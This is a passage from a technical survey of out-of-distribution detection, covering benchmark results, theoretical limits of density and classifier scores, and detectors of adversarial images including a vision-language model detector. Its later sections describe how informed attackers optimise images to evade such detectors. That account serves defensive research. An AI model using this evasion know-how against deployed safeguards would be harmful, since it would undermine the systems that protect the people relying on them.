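| Energy | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 88.2% | 56.6% |
| MCM | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.8% | 42.7% |
| NegPrompt (learned negative prompts) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 94.8% | 23.0% |
| MSP | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 87.3% | 46.1% |
| Energy | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 82.1% | 52.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 92.2% | 28.3% |
| Mixture of experts, nearest neighbour | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 95.9% | 15.8% |

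The paper reports average FPR95s of 48.1% for MSP on DINOv2 and 17.0% for the mixture of experts, but its figures for the four collections average 46.1% and 15.8%.

The energy score detects OOD images better than MSP on CLIP but worse on DINOv2, so the better score again depends on the network. DINOv2's features are much more useful than its logits. The nearest-neighbour score, which uses the features, accepts 28.3% of the OOD images, while the energy score, which uses the logits, accepts 52.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four collections. Zhao and colleagues propose a mixture of experts that replaces the network's last block with several copies, each specialising in a group of related classes.

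Earlier layers of a network can also help. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the MCM score over several layers of CLIP ViT-B/16, using no OOD images to choose the layers. The average FPR95 over the same four sources fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, and the AUROC rose from 90.8% to 93.5%. On textures, the FPR95 fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on SUN it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers, which they trained in several ways on four collections of small images. They grouped the OOD images by how much they differed from the training images. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the OOD images were similar to the training images, and scores based on distances and class boundaries became more competitive as the difference grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the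 best scores were mainly those that measure how badly the usual feature directions reconstruct an image, as ViM does. For catching errors on familiar images, simple probability scores did best on both kinds of network. They ranked scores by the errors that remain among accepted images, not by AUROC or FPR95, so their results cannot be compared with those in the table.

They also tried to predict the best scores for a new network from its features alone. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse. They used eight measurements of this pattern to predict a shortlist of scores for each network. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and applied it to another, ResNet-18. The shortlist's gap to the best available score was 55–80% smaller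 than that of the strongest single fixed score. This comparison favours the shortlist because it is judged by its best member, and an engineer without OOD images would still have to choose one score from it.

### New classes and new styles

A benchmark result means little unless the out-of-distribution (OOD) images differ from the training images in a relevant way. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of a kangaroo is a semantic shift (a new class), while a pencil drawing of a cat is a covariate shift (a known class in a new style).

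Some benchmarks count both images of new classes and unusual images of known classes as inputs to reject, even though the classifier may well recognise a drawn cat. *MM++* (2026), for example, tests its detector on sets of new classes, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage.

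An invented example shows how this can rank the wrong detector first. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 images of new classes and 1,000 images of known classes in new styles. The classifier labels 700 of the restyled images correctly, and each detector rejects the same share of those 700 as of the other 300.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| New-class images accepted | 100 | 400 |
| Restyled images accepted | 700 | 200 |
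| FPR95 on the whole benchmark | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 310 | 460 |
| Right answers rejected | 210 | 560 |

Detector B has the better FPR95, but it accepts more wrong answers and rejects more right ones. Reporting the two kinds of image separately would reveal the problem.

Style can also distort a benchmark that is meant to contain only new classes. If its images come from a different source than the training images, a detector may score well by responding to differences in framing, resolution or processing rather than to the new classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) raise this concern even about carefully checked collections such as NINCO. If an OOD collection accidentally includes known classes, the score instead understates the detector's performance, because correctly accepting those images counts as an error.

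### A test with new classes from the same source

Rozumnyi and colleagues built their benchmark from mistakes in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation photographs that an earlier review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one using image searches and AI-generated descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One photograph, labeled as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. These photographs were collected in the same way as those of familiar classes, so differences in style are much less useful for telling the two groups apart.

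They tested EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with 21 post-hoc scores and report the best result for each collection:

| OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

On NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, Müller and Hein's corrected Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, since choosing the best of 21 scores requires labelled OOD images, which a deployed system lacks. With 655 images, sampling error is less than 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap. But the missing style cues are probably not the only cause, because human checkers had already accepted every photograph in the set as a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label.

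Negative labels help on these images if they include the right relatives. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several vocabularies on eight vision-language models:

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% |
| WordNet words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class, from a language model | 58.6% |
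| The correct names of the 655 images' contents | 13.8% |

Asking a language model for 20 things similar to each class produced about 19,600 labels for the close relatives. Even the best model accepted about 51% of the OOD images without the correct names, and 6% with them. This shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from familiar ones, but the correct names are not available in practice, and a way to find the right words in advance is still missing.

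### Vision-language models that answer questions

Newer vision-language models answer questions about an image in ordinary language, so they may have no fixed list of classes that an input could fall outside, and their developers often don't disclose the training images. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines OOD inputs for these models by how well their training probably covered what an image shows. An object counts as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, even if it belongs to a common category.

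Several models scored how well each image matched a label to find such objects. Objects that all the models marked as poorly matched became hard cases, and those that only some marked became simple cases. After human checks, the benchmark contained about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. Ten leading vision-language models all had notable difficulty with these objects.

OODBench measures whether the models answer correctly, not whether a detector can flag the images, so it gives no AUROC or FPR95 for OOD detection. Its selection method also favours objects that are hard for similar models to match. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a small or partly hidden object as much as an unfamiliar one.

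## Why unfamiliarity scores fail on some inputs

Some failures of an unfamiliarity score come from a small or poorly trained network, and a larger or better-trained one might fix them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, argues that other failures are built into the approach, because a classifier's scores do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Models that estimate the probability of an image have a related problem, and there are mathematical limits on what any detector can learn from familiar images alone.

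### What a classifier's scores measure

The argument concerns classifiers that have trained only on the known classes. It has four premises:

1. An OOD detector should estimate the probability that an input came from somewhere other than the training distribution.
2. Training rewards a classifier for telling the known classes apart. Properties that don't help with this may never appear in its features.
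3. Scores based on the logits measure how clearly an image matches one known class rather than another. A familiar image can be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one can match a known class clearly.
4. Distances between features measure how unusual an image is in the properties the classifier has learned. An unfamiliar image can be ordinary in all of them.

If these arguments are right, neither kind of score estimates the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution, and improving the classifier does not necessarily improve detection.

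Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks, and its confidence on them overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. The network could confuse dogs with trucks because its training only required features that separate trucks from cars.

Ambiguity can make a low top probability evidence that a photograph is familiar. Suppose 20% of familiar photographs show two known classes at once, so the classifier splits its probability between them, and only 10% of unfamiliar photographs produce such a split. A split is then twice as likely for a familiar photograph as for an unfamiliar one.

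Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about these photographs than about the others. Logit scores distinguished them from the new-class images of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers made the opposite error on pictures of striped patterns, which are not an ImageNet class. They were as confident about the stripes as about familiar images, and the logit scores did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

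### Errors that remain whatever the score

If an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7% for detecting the dogs.

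To estimate how much of the error on ImageNet is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both familiar and OOD images, with the correct labels, which a real detector would not have. They then tested it on new images from the same collections. It still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and they call the remaining shortfall in AUROC irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers of the network may contain information that these features lack.

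A second source of error, easier to remove in principle, is that the Mahalanobis distance uses all the features, including many that do not help detect a particular kind of OOD image. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to find a smaller set of useful directions, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist. An engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar images will show therefore cannot tell which directions to keep. Rozumnyi and colleagues' detectors had a similar limitation because the right names for new classes were not available in advance.

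### Larger models, hybrid scores and outlier exposure

Training larger models on more data weakens the second premise, because a network that has learned about many things is more likely to have features that distinguish an unfamiliar object. On ImageNet-OOD, the top-probability score had an FPR95 of 83.2% with a small network, ResNet-18, and 56.2% with the giant version of DINOv2. Even with the giant model, the linear classifier with access to the labels fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC, and practical scores did worse.

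Some of the gains from scale may arise because the models were already trained on the "unfamiliar" classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that detection was much better in those whose training included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Accuracy on familiar images was about the same.

Li and colleagues also tested two hybrid scores, virtual-logit matching (ViM) and the sum of the Mahalanobis and top-probability scores. Both helped many models detect textures, but neither consistently helped on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The network computes logits from features, so an unfamiliar image with familiar features also has familiar logits.

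For a network trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new class, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Training a classifier to be less confident about unusual-looking images also makes it less confident about unusual images of things it should recognise, and the network's accuracy dropped by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as noisy or blurred photographs.

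Another proposed score measures how much several possible versions of the classifier disagree, on the grounds that they should disagree most where training data are scarce. But this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited familiar images, every version would be the same, and even unfamiliar images would score as familiar. In a test with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

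### When foreign images look more probable

A density model learns the distribution of the images themselves, which avoids the classifier's blind spots. It assigns each image x a probability density p(x), also called its likelihood. The obvious rule is to flag images with low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this rule can fail completely. They trained Glow, a model that computes the density exactly, on one image collection and then measured the likelihood of images from another. The table gives the results in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

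| Training images | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. On a logarithmic average, the model assigns images of house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than it assigns the kind of photograph it was trained on. Two other types of density model showed the same effect, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per value. However, a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

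Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much the pixel values vary. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance, so they lie near the middle of the distribution. A single variable shows why this raises the likelihood. Suppose a model has correctly learned a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log density is

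−½ log(2π) − v/2

The average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the training data (v = 1) and −1.04 for the foreign data (v = 0.25), so the foreign data look more probable even though the model matches the training distribution exactly. As this explanation predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers. The full derivation covers only a simplified version of Glow and relies on an approximation, so it doesn't prove that the other models fail for the same reason.

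More recent models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. Its training loss, used as an unfamiliarity score, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately from noisy copies even though it had not trained on them.

A better density model can be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct density is highest at 0 and flags values far away on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, flags the largest values. Its AUROC is 92.1%, the best possible, because larger values are more likely to be OOD. Someone with only the familiar data could not know that the OOD data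 lie to the right.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A more basic difficulty is that the density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so it can differ between two descriptions that contain exactly the same information (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*).

Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x. At x = 0.01, the density is 0.02, a hundredth of its value at x = 1, so a density detector would find the measurement suspicious. Now describe the same measurement by u = x². For a reversible change of coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by the rate at which u changes with x:

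p(u) = p(x) / |du/dx| = 2x / 2x = 1

Every value of u = x² has the same density, so the suspicious measurement, now u = 0.0001, looks as ordinary as any other. Using v = x⁴ reverses the original ranking. The density of v is 1/(2x²), which is 5,000 at x = 0.01 and 0.5 at x = 1, so the measurement that looked rarest at first now looks much more ordinary than the rest.

Squaring x changes the density because it squeezes some ranges together and stretches others, but it does not change the probability of falling in the corresponding range. The probability that x is below 0.01 is 1 in 10,000, and so is the probability that u = x² is below 0.0001.

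Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter the ranking of inputs by density almost arbitrarily. If the data have positive density throughout a convex region, a continuous, reversible change of coordinates can give the points any densities that vary continuously and stay above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, another such change can swap the densities of a familiar point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution, so a detector that uses only density would swap its verdicts on them.

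Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdict should not change when the input is described in a different but reversible way. They agree that engineers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, but point out that even pixel values, which might seem a natural choice, already reflect decisions about the sensor's colour response, the processing of bright and dark areas, and the image size. Someone who trusts densities in pixel coordinates is therefore assuming that those decisions happen to suit anomaly detection.

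The way an input is represented also affects scores based on a classifier's features. For example, Müller and Hein's correction to the Mahalanobis score rescales the features without changing the network.

### Likelihood ratios and typicality

One response is to use a likelihood ratio, which divides the density of an input under the familiar distribution by its density under a "background" distribution that represents anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

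In the example above, if the background is uniform in x, the ratio of familiar density to background density at x = 0.01 is 0.02/1 = 0.02. In terms of u, the familiar density is 1 and the background density is 1/(2x) = 50, so the ratio is still 0.02. But a background that is uniform in u would make the ratio 1 everywhere. The ratio therefore depends on the choice of background instead of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an improvement because it makes the assumption explicit, but they add that the method still requires a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

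For Li and colleagues, the goal of OOD detection is to calculate the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. This also requires some model of the unfamiliar inputs, because the probability depends on what they are like.

A typicality test flags an input whose log density is far from the average in either direction, because images unlike the training data can have too high a likelihood. In many dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the point of highest density. For example, if 3,072 independent values each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest when all are zero, yet nearly every sample lies about √3072 ≈ 55 from that point. A typicality test could in principle catch both uniform images and house numbers.

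Typicality tests still rely on density, so their results also depend on the choice of coordinates. If a change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, every input has exactly the average log density and passes. Other versions of the test check a different quantity, but someone has to choose it, and that choice determines which inputs count as anomalies. For example, under a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the point with every value equal to 0 has a typical average value but an extremely atypical distance from the centre. The point with every value equal to 1 has a typical distance, but its average is about 55 standard deviations from zero.

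### When OOD detection is learnable

The failures so far concern particular methods. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method could come with a general guarantee. For a given family of models and set of possible situations, they call OOD detection learnable if some training procedure that sees only familiar examples approaches the lowest error the family can achieve as the training set grows. It must do so at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

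Fang and colleagues show that this is impossible if the set includes every situation, unless all models in the family accept and reject the same inputs. The obstacle is overlap, where the same image could be either familiar or OOD. Let α be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let R_in and R_out be a model's error on familiar and OOD inputs. A necessary condition for learnability is

lowest [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out

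for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The two lowest values on the right may come from different models, so the condition requires that there be no trade-off between the two errors.

Overlap breaks the condition. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, and everything else is easy to tell apart. If α, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, is 1%, accepting this kind of image causes errors on 0.5% of all inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 9.9%. If α is 50%, accepting it causes errors on 25% and rejecting it causes errors on 5%. The right decision therefore depends on α, and the familiar training images contain no information about α.

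Removing the overlap does not guarantee success. Detection remains unlearnable over all situations without overlap if

- for every possible input, some model in the family would reject it;
- the family has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to the number of inputs on which it can produce every pattern of acceptances and rejections;
- there is no limit to the number of different inputs that a model in the family can accept.

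Ordinary classification is normally learnable when a model has a finite VC dimension, as common neural networks do. OOD detection is harder because the training set contains no OOD examples, whereas a classifier's contains examples of every class. The OOD inputs may lie anywhere that the familiar ones do not. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that when familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

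*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper by the same group, proves similar impossibility results even for detectors judged by AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic and show that several negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learnability. A non-uniform guarantee lets the required training set size depend on the case, whereas a uniform one requires a single size that suffices for every case. With the weaker guarantee, an engineer can know that more data will eventually help, but not how much would be enough in every case.

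### Known kinds of outlier

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single model can simultaneously come arbitrarily close to the lowest error on familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that may occur with that distribution. Narrowing the range of possible outliers makes this condition easier to meet. They conclude that detection can be learnable when OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

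If a factory camera needs to detect only a few known kinds of foreign object, its engineers may be able to collect examples and train the classifier with an extra class for them. Li and colleagues tested such a class in a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect representative examples for the open road, where each unexpected input may be different.

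### The value of an imperfect score

Despite these results, a score can still work well on particular inputs. The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee over a wide range of situations, and the experiments include successes as well as failures. Li and colleagues themselves report that training on many classes generally improves detection.

A score that misses almost half of the unfamiliar images can still be useful. With the giant DINOv2 model, the largest-logit score missed 44.8% of ImageNet-OOD images while flagging 5% of familiar ones. If 1 input in 100 were unfamiliar, about one flag in ten would be correct, and about 0.5% of the accepted inputs would be unfamiliar. A clinic might be willing to review ten flagged images to find one that its classifier should not have read. However, the accepted images can't be assumed safe, and the 0.5% figure holds only while the unfamiliar images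 resemble those in the test.

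## Detectors of adversarial images and how they fare against informed attackers

The unfamiliar images in the previous section evaded detectors by accident, but an attacker can search for images that do so. Researchers have built many detectors specifically for adversarial examples, and in their developers' tests these often catch nearly every altered image. Most of those tests use fixed attacks, which target only the classifier. An adaptive, or informed, attacker also optimises against the detector's score, and few detectors have withstood such an attacker.

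### Unusual activations

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". A person still sees a cat, so the change from cat to dog must arise somewhere in the network's computation. Many detectors look for traces of this change in the network's activations, the values that its layers compute. They assume that the altered photograph produces different activations from a photograph of a real dog.

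Kernel density estimation, which Feinman and colleagues proposed as a detector in 2017, compares an image's features φ(x), taken from the last hidden layer, with those of training images that have the same label:

density(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²) over all training images s with label t

Here t is the label that the classifier gives to x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. The detector flags images with a low density. Carlini and Wagner (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that this approach is appealing because later layers capture what an image shows, so a simple test should work better there than on the raw pixels.

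Metzen and colleagues trained a second network to detect adversarial images from the activations of the classifier's inner layers, while Gong and colleagues trained one that takes the image itself as input. Grosse and colleagues instead retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt these three detectors, each caught about 99% or more of the images from simple attacks.

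### Reactions to harmless changes

Light compression should hardly affect a classifier's answer for an ordinary photograph. An attacker's changes are often finely tuned, however, so compression may disturb them enough to change the answer. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, turn this into a detector that needs no training. It runs the classifier on the image x and on a JPEG-compressed copy x′, and compares the two lists of probabilities, g(x) and g(x′):

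S(x) = min[ D(g(x), g(x′)), D(g(x′), g(x)) ], where D(p, q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are the same. If compression moves the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" from 95% and 5% to 94% and 6%, the score is about 0.001. If it moves them to 40% and 60%, the score is about 0.70.

At a JPEG quality of 92%, VisionGuard's AUROC on ImageNet ranged from 85.6% to 99.8%, depending on the attack. Kernel density estimation was close to chance there, at 43% to 55%. VisionGuard did less well on small images, with AUROCs of 77% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 57% to 96% on handwritten digits. Kantaros and colleagues also treated misclassified ordinary images as inputs to flag, so these figures do not measure attack detection alone. On ImageNet, the classifier misclassified about a quarter of ordinary images.

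VisionGuard could not distinguish clean images from slightly noisy ones. This is an advantage because a little sensor noise or dust on the lens should not cause extra false alarms.

Kantaros and colleagues did not design their detector to stop attackers who know how it works, and they acknowledge that such attackers may be able to bypass it. They suggest choosing the compression at random for each image. In a preliminary test, the AUROC fell by only 2–5% when the attacker's estimate of the score was far from the true value. This test does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who prepares for the whole range of possible compressions.

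Two detectors from 2017 use a similar idea. One blurs the image, and the other, from Feinman and colleagues, switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification and measures how much the answers vary.

### Disagreement between models

An attack computed for one network exploits that network's weaknesses, which a second network with different training may not share. A detector can therefore run both networks and flag images on which they disagree. MirrorCheck, from 2024, applies a related idea to vision-language models. It generates a new image from the model's caption and checks whether that image matches the original.

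This approach is weak because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools others. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The altered images fooled the other 98% of the time, although the average change was about two and a half times as large as the change needed to fool a network directly. An informed attacker also does not need to rely on transfer, because they can attack both networks together.

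### Sparse features in vision-language models

SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The autoencoder trains on the activations that 500,000 ordinary samples produce in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. It has 32,768 features, of which 64 can be active at a time.
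2. The detector's designers run 800 clean and 100 altered images through the model and keep the 256 features whose activity rises most on the altered ones.
3. For a new image, the detector counts how many of these 256 features are active in each small piece of the picture and averages the counts.
4. It flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold that 98% of a separate set of clean images stay below.

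The autoencoder is not trained to recognise attacks. Its designers expected altered images to activate unusual features because such images depart from the patterns of ordinary ones. A simpler signal, the error in reconstructing the activations, hardly differed between clean and altered images.

The best version averages the counts from three layers. It caught 97% of altered images when they came from the same collection and the same attack as those used to choose the features, and 96% when the collection changed, for example from natural photographs to medical images.

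The false alarm rate was less stable. The published results imply that when the collection changed, this version flagged about 8% of clean images on average and 22% in the worst case, although the threshold was meant to allow 2%. The paper reports that 93% of its flags were correct in these tests, but half of the test images were altered. If 1 image in 1,000 were altered, only about 1% of the flags would be correct.

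A detector that uses only one layer of a model can fail against a new attack. One test compared two detectors on images from a newer attack that wasn't designed to evade either of them, using features chosen with an older attack. On one dataset, the detector that used only the layer linking the model's vision and language parts caught 35% of these images, while the three-layer version caught 99%.

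The evaluation of SAEgis used three attacks on vision-language models, none of which adapted to the detector. The results show that the detector's features respond to attacks now in use, but they provide no evidence about an attacker who tries to avoid activating those features.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one fully informed about it, and one who knew how it worked but not its parameters or exact training data. The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Five made successful attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

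Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the unaware attacker, because earlier tests had used weak attacks. Metzen's detector, for example, caught 99% of the images from simple attacks but only 81% from a stronger one, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

The table gives results for five of the detectors. "Change" is the average L2 distance between the original and altered images, compared with attacks on an unprotected classifier.

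| Signal | Unaware attacker, strong attack | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded; change 10% larger |
| Second network that looks at the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded; change 13% larger |
| Second network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; change 34% larger but still invisible |
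| Kernel density | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on digits; change 86% larger and starting to show |
| Variation when parts of the network are off | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded |

Hiding the detector's parameters did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the classifier with the extra class on separate halves of the data, gave the attacker one copy and tested the altered images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, and the attacker had to change the images only 4% more. An attacker with 5% of the training data could also defeat the kernel density detector.

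Some of the signals turned out to depend on quirks of the test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that altered images contain more of the lowest-ranked patterns in a principal component analysis, which ranks patterns by how much they vary across the images. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this for handwritten digits, but found that it happened because almost every digit image has a black border, where the attacks left faint traces. An attacker could avoid the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, the difference disappeared.

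Kernel density had an even more basic problem on CIFAR-10, where 80% of altered images had a higher density than the originals. They therefore looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of their own. Kantaros and colleagues later reported AUROCs of 81–97% for the same kind of detector on CIFAR-10 and noted the contradiction. The two studies used different networks and attack settings, and the later one also counted ordinary misclassified images among the inputs to flag.

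### Later defences and the same result

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) summarises how researchers have repeatedly broken proposed defences. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven obscured the information that an attack uses to improve its image, which makes the usual attacks fail without removing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues got round all seven. Tramèr and colleagues then tested thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and found that adaptive attacks could break every one. Both sets of defences included detectors as well as other kinds.

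Adversarial training and certified defences can survive adaptive tests, but both have drawbacks. Adversarial training, which teaches the classifier to label altered images correctly, makes it less accurate on ordinary images and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Certified defences come with a proof that small enough changes to an image won't alter its label, but the proof usually doesn't cover all the changes a person would fail to notice. The proofs also take a lot of computation.

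Zhang and colleagues point out that a defence that stops 95% of attempts may not be enough, because an attacker can test different versions of an image in private and publish only one that works. If each version had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tested 14 would have a better than even chance of finding one that works.

### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a more recent detector, trained on attacks aimed at the detector itself. The method leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to check the classifier's answers.

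One detection method starts by selecting, for each class, up to 256 of the classifier's activations that best separate real members of the class from altered images that the classifier mistakes for members. The typical values of these activations on real members form the class's "activation signature".

The signatures help produce difficult training examples, which are altered images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier and also match the signature of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give each of them its original label. On ordinary images, it learns to predict the correct labels and to reproduce the classifier's probabilities, which keeps its predictions close to the classifier's.

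The signatures play no part once training is over. The classifier gives an image a label ŷ, and the detector measures how little the verifier supports that label:

S(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

If the classifier says "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 15%, the score is 0.85. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class, using ordinary images that the classifier had given that label. They chose the score that 95% of these images stay below, so the detector should raise false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the false-alarm rate was 5.55%.

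In the adaptive evaluation, each attack tried to fool both the classifier and the verifier. For each attack, the researchers kept 1,000 altered images that the classifier had given the attacker's chosen label. They repeated this for three training runs. The L∞ attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The L2 attack, which follows an earlier method by Carlini and Wagner (CW), had a budget of 3.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10.

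| Attack | Used in training? | AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Bypassed the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L∞) | Yes | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| APGD (L∞) | No | 79.1% | 38.6% | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack, refined (L∞) | No | 79.2% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| CW-style (L2) | No | 64.5% | 2.7% | 95.6% |

The last two columns do not add up to 100%, presumably because the bypass rate comes from the separate class thresholds, whose actual false alarm rate was slightly above 5%.

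The verifier caught about 39% of the altered images from all three L∞ attacks, including the two it had not trained on. However, these attacks are similar and share a budget. Under the L2 attack, the verifier missed almost 96% of the altered images. It flagged them less often than it flagged ordinary images, even though its AUROC of 64.5% was well above chance.

One reason may be that the verifier was trained only on L∞ attacks. The L2 limit is also looser than the L∞ limit on small images. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels, the L∞ limit, gives an L2 distance of only about 1.74, while the L2 attack allowed 3.0. Results on other images fit this explanation. Among images from the L2 attack, 94.5% bypassed the detector on house numbers, which are also small, but only 37.6% did on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. If the researchers kept these photographs at their original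 96 by 96 pixels, the L∞ limit allowed an L2 distance of up to 5.2, so the L2 attack had the tighter limit.

### What the verifier costs

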